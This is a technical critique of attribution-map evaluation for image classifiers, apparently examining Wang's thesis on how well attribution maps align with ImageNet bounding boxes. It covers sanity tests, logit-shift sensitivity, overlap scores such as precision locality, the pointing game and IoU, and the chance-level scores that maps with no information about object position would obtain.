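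Wang writes that Adebayo and colleagues showed that both the gradient and Integrated Gradients passed the test, which overstates the result for Integrated Gradients. Wang then ran the test on BIG with a ResNet-50 and judged that BIG passed because its curve resembled theirs. But Wang compared absolute values, the measure on which Integrated Gradients had looked least sensitive to the weights.

Wang rejects Grad-CAM and related methods because "there is no faithfulness justification" for them. Grad-CAM is not complete, and no theorem shows that it is the best predictor of changes in the output. But it passed the randomisation test, which Wang uses to exclude other methods, more clearly than Integrated Gradients did. Its coarse grid and the wide area of the image that feeds each cell are better reasons for caution, and they apply to Bang and colleagues' scores for 195 ImageNet classifiers.

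Passing the test also doesn't show that a map is accurate, because a map can change completely when the weights change and still mark the wrong pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet.

### Methods that trace edges

Guided Backpropagation failed the test. It computes the gradient by working backwards through the layers, but sets every negative value to zero on the way. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps looked the same no matter how many layers they randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier.

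Nie, Zhang and Patel had reached a similar conclusion through theory in 2018. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Nie and colleagues showed that under certain conditions Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet, an older related method, are unaffected by random weights and seem to recover part of the input image.

Adebayo and colleagues use a tiny network with a single 3 by 3 filter to explain how edges can appear. Each unit is either on or off, and the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are on. In an even patch of sky, every pixel has the same pattern of units around it and so the same gradient. At the edge of a roof, the pattern and the gradient both change. They suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

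Wang is right to leave out Guided Backpropagation, because a method that traces edges would ruin a comparison with boxes. Photographers tend to focus on the subject and blur the background, so most sharp edges lie on the object. Every classifier, including one with random weights, would get a high overlap score, and the score would depend on the photograph instead of the classifier.

### Adding the same function to every logit

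The main objection to these maps is that Wang and colleagues compute attributions for the logit of one class. As described earlier, adding the same function g(x) to every logit adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient, so the maps can change while every probability stays the same. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single logit and its gradient are "meaningless on their own".

An overlap score based on logits can therefore change even when the classifier's behaviour does not. Suppose the gradient of the "cat" logit is 3 on a pixel inside the box and 1 on a couch pixel outside it, so that 75% of the attribution is inside. Adding 8 times the couch pixel's brightness to every logit changes the gradient to 3 inside and 9 outside, which lowers the score to 25%. Subtracting the couch pixel's brightness from every original logit instead would raise the score to 100%. All three classifiers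 give the same probabilities for every photograph.

The same thing happens with the other methods. The Integrated Gradients map changes by the Integrated Gradients map of g. BIG's baseline stays the same because no label has changed, but its map now also includes the attributions of g along the path. The Grad-CAM map changes if g depends on the grids in the last layer. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this with a deliberately altered VGG19 whose heatmaps highlight the upper left corner.

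The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same whichever function g is added to all the logits. The g a classifier ends up with depends instead on its architecture, starting weights and optimiser, so two classifiers that behave alike could have different common parts in their logits. The argument proves that this can happen, but it does not show how much it affects the maps of ordinary classifiers, which usually look sensible.

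Srinivas and Fleuret tried to explain why gradient-based attribution maps look sensible. They interpreted each logit as a measure of how typical the picture is of that logit's class. On this reading, the gradient of the cat logit shows which changes would make the picture more typical of a cat. This differs from showing what distinguishes cats from other animals. For example, having four legs makes an animal more typical of a cat but doesn't distinguish it from a dog.

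To test the idea, they trained versions of a ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training objective that made its logits better measures of typicality, another had one that made them worse, and a third was trained to have small gradients. They then removed the pixels that each gradient map ranked least important. The version with better typicality and the version with small gradients had the best maps, and the version with worse typicality had the worst.

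Srinivas and Fleuret also used all the maps to choose pixels to remove for one ordinary classifier. Maps from the two best versions identified its unimportant pixels better than its own gradient did. So a classifier can have a poor map for reasons unrelated to the features it uses, and an overlap score cannot distinguish a poor map from a classifier that relies on features outside the box. They suspect that training against adversarial attacks affects maps in a similar way, which matters for Wang's comparison of ordinary and robust classifiers.

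### Explaining a difference between classes

One remedy is to attribute the difference between two logits, such as f_cat − f_dog. The common function g cancels, and the map shows what favours "cat" over "dog". The map may change depending on which other class the researcher chooses. The obvious candidate is the class with the second-highest logit.

Another remedy is to attribute the log-probability. Its gradient is

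∇log p_y = Σ_{k≠y} p_k · (∇f_y − ∇f_k)

This combines the comparisons with all other classes, giving the most weight to the most likely ones, so g cancels and there is no need to choose a single class to compare against. The gradient of the probability is p_y times as large and gives the same overlap score. With Integrated Gradients, the two scores can differ because p_y changes along the path from black to the photograph.

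The gradient of a log-probability becomes tiny when the classifier is very confident. If it is 99.9% sure of "cat", for example, the other probabilities add up to only 0.001. An overlap score is a ratio, so the gradient's size cancels in principle, but Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can dominate a gradient this small. They also show that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee similar gradients. Adding a ripple of height 0.001 to the loss barely changes it, but a narrow enough ripple can change its slope by 10 or more. Integrated Gradients is less vulnerable to such ripples because they largely average out along the path.

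It is also unclear whether maps of logits are worse in practice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient-based methods and methods that integrate gradients localised better when explaining logits than when explaining probabilities, while methods in the Grad-CAM family tended to do better with probabilities. A reasonable check would be to score every classifier using both logits and probabilities. If the ranking changes, the logit-based ranking cannot be taken as a ranking of the classifiers' behaviour.

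### Limits that no single method escapes

Changing the output from a logit to a log-probability leaves some problems unsolved. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit for every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of functions of single pixels, each pixel gets the attribution it would get on its own.

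Suppose a model's only input is one pixel, and its output is 0 when the pixel is black and 1 at the pixel's actual brightness of 0.6. Completeness fixes the attribution at 1, whether the output is rising, falling or flat around 0.6. The theorem extends this to networks with many pixels. For any two ways the output might respond to a pixel near its actual value, there are classifiers that respond in these two ways and have the same attribution for that pixel. In the worst case, a test that relies on the attribution alone therefore does no better than random guessing at telling the two responses apart.

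The theorem applies only when the baseline lies outside the range of changes under study, as a black image normally does. It does not cover Grad-CAM, which does not satisfy completeness, or the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues show is reliable for small enough changes. The theorem as stated also does not cover BIG, because BIG's baseline depends on the classifier, but BIG may still be unreliable.

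The worst case may not be typical, so they also tested trained networks. On three sets of small images, they changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attribution could predict the direction of the effect or whether it would be large. Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and three other methods all performed about as well as guessing. The gradient did better on some simple tabular datasets, so the difficulty is partly specific to images.

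This evidence is less direct for overlap scores, which add up attributions over thousands of pixels. Errors on single pixels could cancel out in that sum, unless they are systematically larger inside or outside the box. The theorem also holds for groups of pixels, so cancellation is not guaranteed, but the experiment did not test groups.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the classifier many times on altered inputs. They calculate that if the classifier's output changes smoothly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a reaction to a ten-pixel watermark over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For the cat on the couch, the question concerns one large region, and showing the classifier the cat against other backgrounds would address it more directly than a map does.

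*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features, such as neighbouring pixels, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on equally good models that use the features differently. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants one ranking to hold for all such models. It matters less here, because the purpose of measuring feature alignment is to find differences between models that perform equally well.

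### Vision transformers

Many recent classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the photograph into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and combine information from all patches through a mechanism called attention. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients still work on them, but Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which has no direct counterpart in a transformer. Researchers have therefore developed methods for transformers, such as AttnLRP, which passes the output value back through the network layer by layer according to fixed rules.

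The choice among these methods can determine which classifier appears better aligned. *ALign Once to Explain* reports results on a test that puts four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measures what share of the positive attribution for a class falls on the photograph of that class. An even spread would score 25%. The three models in the table have the same basic architecture but were trained differently. DINOv3 learned from images without labels, SigLIP2 from images with text, and the third model from labelled images.

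| Model (ViT-B/16) | AttnLRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 62.0% | 36.2% |
| Trained on labels | 55.8% | 43.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 54.4% | 38.8% |

One test uses grids instead of human-drawn boxes, but it also measures the share of positive attribution in a region. In this test, DINOv3 ranks first among the classifiers with AttnLRP and last with Integrated Gradients, and it scores about 34% with two other transformer methods. A ranking of classifiers based on a single attribution method may therefore be a result of the method.

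Faithfulness tests have not settled which method to trust. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removed each photograph's 196 patches one by one, starting with either the most or the least important, and compared how quickly the classifier failed. On ImageNet, four methods scored between 0.27 and 0.38, with clear differences between them. *HiLRP* (2026), however, compared 15 methods on ten architectures and found that Faithfulness Correlation, a widely used measure, could not distinguish between methods on modern vision transformers. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) had already found that different measures seem to capture different properties, and that results on one dataset may not hold on another.

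*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test to a transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch, and the maps changed a great deal when its weights were replaced with random values. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test can only rule out maps that don't depend on the weights.

Researchers also still use boxes to choose between attribution methods. *DAVE* (2026) proposes a method for vision transformers and evaluates it partly by the share of attribution inside ImageNet's official boxes. Choosing a method because it scores well on this test and then using the same boxes to evaluate classifiers is circular, because the method may score well by highlighting objects regardless of which features the classifier uses.

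Training can have a similar effect. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trained vision transformers to keep their attribution maps consistent when the image is changed, such as by flipping. Localisation improved most under the attribution method used in training, and only part of the gain carried over to a gradient-based method. If the classifiers had simply come to rely more on the objects, the gain should have been similar under both methods.

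## The scores that compare a map with a box

An overlap score turns an attribution map and a box into a single number. Researchers use many such scores, and the same map can get a perfect mark on one and nearly zero on another.

A small example shows how the scores differ. An image of 4 by 4 pixels has a box of 2 by 2 pixels. The attributions inside the box are +4, +3, +2 and −1. Outside it, three pixels have +1, two have −1, and the other seven have 0.

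### Adding up the attribution

Precision locality is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box. Let A_j be the attribution of pixel j, let A_j⁺ be A_j if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and let G be the set of pixels in the box. Then

precision = Σ_{j in G} A_j⁺ / Σ_j A_j⁺

In the example, the positive attribution is 9 inside the box and 12 in total, so precision locality is 9/12 = 0.75. Other papers call this score the energy game or the energy-based pointing game. Of all the scores, it comes closest to measuring how much of the evidence for "cat" lies on the cat rather than the couch.

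Wang pairs it with recall locality:

recall = Σ_{j in G} A_j⁺ / Σ_{j in G} |A_j|

This comes to 9/10 = 0.90. The name "recall locality" is misleading, because recall normally means the share of relevant items that a search finds, which here would be the share of the box that the map covers. Recall locality instead measures how much of the attribution inside the box is positive, on the assumption that everything in the box should count in favour of the label.

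That reasoning does not suit the plain gradient, which can be negative on dark fur even if the fur supports the label "cat". On the same ordinary ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues found an average recall locality of 0.50 for the plain gradient and 0.87 for Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG). BIG scores higher largely because its baseline makes most attributions positive.

F1 locality combines the two scores:

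F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for the example is 0.82. The formula is the harmonic mean, though Wang's text calls it a geometric mean. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two numbers. F1 depends heavily on the attribution method because recall does. On that ResNet-50, BIG's average precision was 0.54 and the plain gradient's was 0.47. Putting the average precision and recall into the formula gives F1 scores of about 0.67 and 0.48, so a gap of 0.07 in precision becomes a gap of almost 0.2 in F1.

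Negative attribution outside the box does not affect precision, recall or F1. All three would stay the same if the two outside pixels with −1 had −100 instead. A classifier whose "cat" score drops sharply whenever there is grass in the background depends heavily on grass, but it could still get an F1 locality of 1.

An even simpler map also gets a perfect score. It has a positive attribution at one pixel in the box and zero at every other pixel in the image. All the positive attribution is then inside the box, and nothing inside it is negative, so precision, recall and F1 all equal 1. If the box around a cat holds 20,000 pixels, this map would describe a classifier that used only one of them.

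People can recognise a dog from its face, so a classifier that relies on the face alone should get a high score for feature alignment. Requiring the map to cover the whole box would therefore be the wrong fix. Precision locality does give this classifier a high score, but it sets no lower limit on the size of the part, and some parts are too small for a person to use.

Sums are also sensitive to extreme values. If one of the +1 pixels outside the box were +100 instead, precision locality would fall from 0.75 to 9/111, or 0.08, even though the other 15 pixels are unchanged. If the +4 pixel inside the box were +100 instead, precision locality would rise to 105/108, or 0.97.

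Schulz and colleagues ran into this problem when they used boxes to grade attribution methods. They rejected the share of attribution inside the box as a score because a few pixels with extreme values dominated the sum, making the plain gradient look like the best method for ResNet-50. On the score they adopted instead, the plain gradient got 0.26, lower than every method except random maps. This result is directly relevant to Wang's measurements, which include plain gradients on a ResNet-50.

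Wang keeps the sums because labeling each pixel only as important or unimportant would lose how important it is. This is a fair reason, since a pixel with an attribution of 4 should count for more than a pixel with 1. But it assumes that the largest values are the most trustworthy, and they may be the least trustworthy when the map uses plain gradients.

### Using only the order of the pixels

The pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest attribution. If that pixel is inside the box, the photograph is a hit; otherwise, it is a miss. The score for a dataset is the share of photographs that are hits. The example is a hit because its highest attribution, +4, is inside the box. It would still be a hit if every pixel outside the box had an attribution of +3.9.

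A coarse map can fail the pointing game because of where the object falls on its grid. The highest point of a Grad-CAM map lies at the centre of a grid cell, so when a small object sits between two centres, no map on that grid can put its peak on the object. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that an object has to be about two cells wide and two cells high to avoid this problem. On the 7 by 7 grid of a ResNet-50, four cells cover 8% of the photograph. The average box around a basketball in ImageNet covers 2%, which is about one cell.

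Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested the idea by combining the coarse map with one from a finer layer. This raised the pointing game score by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest. So if two classifiers have grids of different sizes, the grids may account for some of the difference between their scores.

Schulz and colleagues use more of the map. If the box contains n pixels, they take the n pixels with the highest attributions and compute the share that lies in the box. The box in the example has four pixels. The four highest attributions are +4, +3 and +2 inside the box and one of the +1s outside it, so the score is 3/4.

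Extreme values have little effect on this top-n share. Changing an outside pixel from +1 to +100 leaves it at 3/4, since that pixel takes the place of another outside pixel. The drawback is that the size of the box, rather than the classifier, determines how many pixels are counted. If a classifier relies on a cat's eyes, only a few hundred pixels may have substantial attributions, while the box holds 20,000. The remaining places go to pixels with attributions close to zero, whose order is mostly noise. If only one pixel is positive and the rest are zero, tie-breaking determines every place but one.

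The score also ignores how far apart the values are. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, illustrate this with three artificial maps of an object whose box covers a quarter of the image:

- The first map has 1 everywhere inside the box and 0 outside.
- The second has 1 inside and 0.25 outside.
- The third has 0.25 inside and 0 outside.

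The highest values in each map fill the box exactly, so all three maps have a top-n share of 1, but precision locality separates the second map from the other two. The second map's attribution adds up to 0.25 inside the box and 0.1875 outside, as multiples of the image's area, so its precision is 0.57.

### Counting the pixels above a threshold

Other scores first divide the pixels into important and unimportant ones and then compare two sets. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, define three of them. G is again the set of pixels in the box, S is the set of pixels that the attribution map marks as important, and vertical bars stand for the number of pixels in a set:

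ground-truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

Ground-truth coverage, or recall, is the share of the box that the map marks. Saliency coverage is the share of the marked pixels that lie in the box, so it resembles precision locality but gives every marked pixel the same weight. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both the box and the marked region, divided by the number in at least one of them. It equals 1 only if the map marks exactly the pixels in the box.

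If every pixel with a positive attribution counts as important, the example has six important pixels, three of them in the box. Ground-truth coverage is then 3/4, saliency coverage is 3/6, and IoU is 3/7, or 0.43.

The three numbers are not independent. Dividing the size of the union by the size of the intersection gives

1/IoU = 1/(ground-truth coverage) + 1/(saliency coverage) − 1

The IoU can therefore be calculated from the two coverages, and it is never higher than either of them. A low IoU is ambiguous by itself, because the map may have marked too little of the box or too much outside it. The map with a single positive pixel does score poorly on ground-truth coverage and IoU, even though its saliency coverage is 1. In the 4 by 4 image, both scores are 1/4, and in a box of 20,000 pixels they would be practically zero.

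A classifier that relies on a dog's face also gets a low ground-truth coverage and a low IoU. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that a person may need only the face to recognise a dog, and may need the ice rink to recognise a hockey puck. IoU is low when a classifier relies on either, so it is better suited to testing whether a program finds the whole object than to testing which features a classifier uses.

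All three scores depend on the threshold. The table applies several thresholds to the same map from the 4 by 4 example.

| Pixels that count as important | Ground-truth coverage | Saliency coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 2 or more | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 or more | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 or more | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Researchers differ on which threshold to use. Wang and colleagues use a threshold of zero and call the resulting IoU "localization". This score counts a barely positive pixel the same as a strongly positive one, and it hardly separated the attribution methods they compared. On the ordinary ResNet-50, seven of the eight methods scored between 0.33 and 0.35, while their precision locality ranged from 0.46 to 0.55. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues set the threshold at half of the map's maximum and also report results at 0.3 and 0.7 of the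 maximum.

For plain gradients, Boggust and colleagues take absolute values and set the threshold one standard deviation above the mean. In the example, this threshold is 2.08, so only the +4 and the +3 pass and the IoU is 0.50. Keeping the signs lowers the threshold to 1.93, which also lets in the +2 and raises the IoU by half, to 0.75. Many papers would mention this choice only briefly, if at all.

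If the number of important pixels is fixed, photographs with large objects score poorly whatever the classifier does. For example, if the top 5% of pixels count as important and the box covers half of the photograph, even a map whose important pixels all fall inside the box has an IoU of only 0.1. Boggust and colleagues recommend such thresholds only if the objects are about the same size in every image, as they may be in standardised medical pictures.

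They also warn against comparing scores across attribution methods or thresholds. Maps made of connected regions, such as those from Grad-CAM, often score higher than plain gradient maps, whose pixels are scattered. The same caution should apply to comparing scores across classifiers, since some have noisier maps than others.

The effective heat ratio uses many thresholds instead of a single chosen one. At each threshold, Zhang and colleagues add up the attribution inside the box and divide it by the number of pixels above the threshold anywhere in the image. They then take the area under the curve of these ratios, which amounts to averaging them. A map scores high if its values inside the box are high and few pixels outside the box exceed even the low thresholds.

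Zhang and colleagues call the thresholds quantiles, but ordinary quantiles would not produce the result they report. A quantile depends only on the order of the pixels, so it would select the same pixels in the first and second artificial maps and give both the same score. Their example works if the thresholds are attribution levels between 0 and 1. The first map then scores 1. The second has a ratio of 0.25 for thresholds up to 0.25, because all pixels pass, and a ratio of 1 above that, which averages to 0.81. The third has a ratio of 0.25 up to the same threshold and 0 above it, which averages to 0.06.

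But the third map is the first one divided by four. A low score for it makes sense only if the absolute size of attributions is meaningful, and with gradients it often is not. Precision locality is 1 for both the first and third maps.

Zhang and colleagues present the effective heat ratio as a measure of how finely a map picks out the object. The ratio does not establish that the map is faithful. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.42 and Grad-CAM scored 0.28, even though Guided Backpropagation fails the randomisation test and Grad-CAM passes it.

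### From one photograph to a dataset

Each score describes one photograph, and researchers usually report an average. Wang averages F1 locality over 1,000 photographs. Researchers have to average the F1 scores themselves, because computing F1 from mean precision and mean recall can give a very different number. For example, if one photograph has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and another has the reverse, each has an F1 of 0.33, so their average F1 is also 0.33. But their mean precision and mean recall are both 0.6, which would give an F1 of 0.6.

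An average can also hide the photographs that matter most. Suppose one classifier has a precision locality of 0.75 on every photograph, while another has 1 on three quarters of them and 0 on the rest. Their means are equal, but the second classifier probably uses a shortcut on a quarter of the photographs, which a developer would want to know. Its median is 1, so reporting only the median would make it look flawless. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report medians for precision locality because its distribution is strongly skewed, but they add the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the scores. For the second classifier, even that range could leave out most of the failures.

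Researchers in some fields pool the pixels of all images into one score. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) reports cumulative IoU (cIoU), which is normally the sum of all intersections divided by the sum of all unions. Large objects dominate this score. If a large object has an intersection of 9,000 pixels and a union of 10,000, and a small one has an intersection of 0 and a union of 1,000, the mean IoU is 0.45 but the cIoU is 0.82.

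The choice of photographs also matters. Wang and colleagues kept only those that the classifier labelled correctly. This makes the maps easier to interpret, because the classifier's answer matches the dataset label, but it also excludes cases in which relying on the wrong features led to a wrong answer.

### The eight patterns of Shared Interest

Boggust and colleagues include photographs that the classifier got wrong, and they sort the photographs instead of averaging their scores. The sorting uses the coverage scores and whether the classifier was right, and it gives eight patterns. Their ImageNet examples use a ResNet-50 and LIME, an attribution method that hides random combinations of patches and estimates how much each patch contributes to the output. They count the five patches with the largest positive contributions as important.

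| Scores | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned: almost the whole box around a trailer truck matters | Confuser: a moped, labelled "motor scooter" from the right region |
| High saliency coverage, low ground-truth coverage | Sufficient subset: a tractor recognised by its tyre | Insufficient subset: a shopping cart with two dogs in it, labelled "whippet" |
| High ground-truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Context dependent: a streetcar recognised together with its tracks | Context confusion: a trailer truck next to a field, labelled "harvester" |
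| Low IoU | Sufficient context: a snowmobile recognised by the rider's helmet | Distractor: a moped in front of a church, labelled "church" |

The patterns call for different remedies. Confusers often have an ambiguous or wrong label, as with the moped. Sufficient context cases are the ones to check for shortcuts, because the classifier got the right answer from something outside the box. An average over the dataset would mix these two kinds of case.

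The definitions are less precise than they look in the table. Boggust and colleagues leave it to users to decide what counts as "high" and "low", which they should do from the distribution of scores for the method and threshold. The patterns also overlap. Since IoU cannot exceed either coverage score, a photograph with low ground-truth coverage always has a low IoU. The tractor recognised by its tyre therefore also meets the definition of sufficient context, although the tyre is part of the tractor. Checking whether saliency coverage is also low would separate the two cases.

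The shopping cart image shows a weakness of every score in this section. The classifier relied on the faces of the dogs, which were inside the cart's box because the dogs were sitting in the cart. Saliency coverage was therefore high, although the classifier had used a different object from the one in the label. The wrong prediction revealed the problem here, but a classifier that had learned to predict "shopping cart" from a dog in this position would have looked well aligned.

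Sorting by pattern was useful in at least one realistic trial. Boggust and colleagues spent 30 minutes with a dermatologist examining a classifier that labels photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. They used outlines of the lesions instead of boxes. Under the sufficient-context pattern, they found a series of photographs in which the classifier had relied on objects beside the lesion that appeared only in benign pictures. The dermatologist said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many of these photographs there were.

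The same dermatologist was not worried when the classifier used the skin around a lesion as well as the lesion itself. Cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge, so the classifier might have picked up something real. This example involves only one expert and one classifier, but it shows how people can use the scores to find the photographs that need an expert's judgement.

### Scores in current use

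Overlap scores were still in use in November 2026, when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues graded attribution methods with precision locality, the pointing game and IoU. They used everyday photographs with boxes and brain scans with outlines of tumours. They write that annotations record where the target is, while the evidence a model relies on "need not coincide with the annotated region", so the annotation is only a proxy for that evidence. They also add tests that alter the image and do not rely on the annotation.

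Researchers now make similar comparisons for vision-language models, which take an image and a text and write an answer. In October, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki made heatmaps showing which parts of an image such a model associates with a phrase like "the lady with the blue shirt", and compared them with object masks instead of boxes. For the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, thresholding the heatmap gave a cumulative IoU of 66.2% on one standard test set. Using the heatmap to guide SAM2, a program that outlines objects, raised this to 77.4%. The model and heatmap were the same in both cases, so the extra 11 points came from SAM2's ability to find the edges of objects.

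Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also report precision locality divided by the share of the image that the annotation covers, to correct for the advantage of large boxes.

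## The score a model gets by chance

Large boxes have this advantage even when the map carries no information about where the object is. The score such a map gets is the chance level. For the photographs Wang used, it is probably close to 0.5, which is also about what ordinary classifiers scored.

### Chance levels for precision, recall and F1

Let a be the share of the image that the box covers. Suppose the attribution has nothing to do with position, so that every one of the N pixels has the same expected share of the positive attribution. The shares add up to 1, so each pixel's expected share is 1/N. The box contains aN pixels, which gives

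precision = aN · (1/N) = a

A few extreme pixels make the score of a single photograph noisier, but they do not shift this average.

Recall locality depends on the signs of the attributions inside the box. If positive and negative values are equally common and equally large, about half of the magnitude in any box is positive, so recall is about 0.5. The F1 formula then gives

F1 = 2 · a · 0.5 / (a + 0.5) = a / (a + 0.5)

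If all attributions are positive, recall is 1 and the chance level of F1 rises to 2a / (1 + a).

| Share of image inside the box | Precision at chance | F1 at chance, half of attribution positive | F1 at chance, all attribution positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 47% | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 79% | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.88 |

A map of pure noise gets an F1 locality of 0.6 for a bus that nearly fills the frame, but the same score would be impressive for a tennis ball on a lawn.

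When box sizes vary, the average F1 at chance is somewhat lower than the formula gives for a box of average size. If half of the boxes cover 20% of the image and half cover 74%, the average coverage is 47%, but the average F1 at chance is 0.44 instead of the 0.48 that the formula gives for 47%.

### How far Wang's scores are from chance

Wang and colleagues tested the plain gradient on an ordinary ResNet-50 and got a precision of 0.47 and an F1 of 0.48. These are exactly the scores expected by chance if the average box covers 47% of the image, but neither their paper nor Wang's thesis reports the average box area.

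Their IoU scores, which count every pixel with a positive attribution, allow an estimate. If half of the pixels are positive, both inside and outside the box, the intersection covers a/2 of the image and the union covers a + (1 − a)/2, so

IoU = a / (1 + a)

The reported IoU for plain gradients was 0.33, which gives an a of about 0.49. This estimate requires the gradients' signs to be evenly mixed, but it would hold even if the largest gradients were all on the object, because the IoU ignores gradient size. A result from an adversarially robust ResNet-50 supports the estimate. The plain gradient had a higher precision on that model but the same IoU of 0.33, as one would expect if the IoU mostly reflects the size of the boxes.

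An average of 49% is well above the 35.8% that Russakovsky and colleagues found for the average ImageNet class, but cropping could explain much of the gap. Software for ImageNet classifiers commonly shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels. This removes 23% of the area of a square photograph. If the whole box falls inside the crop, a box that covered 35.8% of the photograph covers 47% of the crop, so the chance level should always be calculated from the cropped image.

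The table compares the results on the ordinary ResNet-50 with the estimated chance level. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the photograph. The F1 scores again come from the average precision and recall. The last row is a calculation for a map that gives every pixel the same positive attribution.

| Map | Precision | Precision minus 0.49 | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
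| Plain gradient | 0.47 | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | +0.01 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | +0.06 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| BIG | 0.54 | +0.05 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Same value everywhere | 0.49 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The scores for the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients are within the uncertainty of the estimate, so they give no evidence that either method favours the object. SmoothGrad and BIG seem to favour it slightly. SmoothGrad has the highest precision, but BIG has a much higher F1. A uniform map, which contains no information about the photograph or the classifier, would score almost as high as BIG.

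In the thesis, Wang measured F1 locality for five trained classifiers and for a ResNet-50 with random weights. The trained classifiers scored close to 0.5, which Wang describes as "weak alignment" between the attributions and the boxes. Their scores were clearly different from the random network's only when the attributions were computed with BIG, and not with the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients.

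Wang's explanation that this result is due to the trained classifiers, not the attribution methods or the score, is hard to accept. The trained ResNet-50 picks the right one of 1,000 labels for 76.1% of test photographs, while a network with random weights gives labels unrelated to what the photograph shows. The two networks must rely on very different things, yet they get about the same score. Wang partly concedes this, writing that the trained models have presumably learned some useful features that the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients cannot show. But if these two methods cannot show what a model has learned, a low score from them is poor evidence that the model's alignment is weak.

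When the boxes cover about half of the image, a map with no information about the object's position would score about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary classifier could get this score because it responds to faint patterns all over the picture, in which case an even spread of attribution would be correct. It could also get this score if it relied on the object but the gradient was too noisy to show it.

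### Why boundary-based maps get a high recall

Most of BIG's lead in F1 comes from its recall. If the plain gradient had BIG's recall, its F1 would be 0.61. A two-class linear classifier shows why BIG's recall is high wherever the box is.

Let the classifier's output be f(x) = w · x + b, where w contains one weight for each pixel and b is a constant. A positive output means "cat". The boundary is where f is zero, and the shortest path to it runs in the direction of w. For a photograph x, the nearest boundary point x′ therefore satisfies

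x_j − x′_j = f(x) · w_j / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The gradient at pixel j is w_j everywhere along the path. BIG multiplies the change in the pixel by this gradient:

BIG_j = (x_j − x′_j) · w_j = f(x) · w_j² / ‖w‖²

A square is never negative, and f(x) is positive for any photograph that the classifier labels "cat", so no pixel can have a negative attribution. Recall locality is therefore 1 whether the box is around the cat, around the couch, or in a random place.

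For example, suppose an image has only two pixels, both inside the box, with weights 3 and −4, and the output is 5. The plain gradient is 3 and −4, so recall is 3/7, or 0.43. For the same classifier, the BIG attributions are 5 · 9/25 = 1.8 and 5 · 16/25 = 3.2, so recall is 1.

With more than two classes, some negative values come back. The path to the boundary now depends on the weights of both "cat" and the class on the other side, say "dog", but Wang and colleagues attribute only the "cat" logit. Each attribution is then proportional to

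(w_cat,j − w_dog,j) · w_cat,j

This is negative if the dog weight has the same sign as the cat weight and is larger, but such cases contribute little. If the cat and dog weights are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero, 94% of the total attribution is positive. If the weights have a correlation of 0.5, as those of two similar animals might, 85% is positive. The measured recall on the ordinary ResNet-50 was 87%.

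A ResNet-50 is not linear, so the close match may be partly luck, but the same mechanism applies. Reversing the attack's changes to pixels tends to raise the current label's score, whether the pixels are in the sky or on the cat.

Wang and colleagues allow that BIG's high recall may be partly due to its reference point, since a point on the boundary may filter out noisy features better than a black image does. They raised this possibility after comparing each map with its boundary-based counterpart. Plain gradient maps closer to their counterpart tended to have higher precision (correlation 0.46) but slightly lower recall (correlation −0.19). If recall measured how well a map locates the object, it should have risen with precision.

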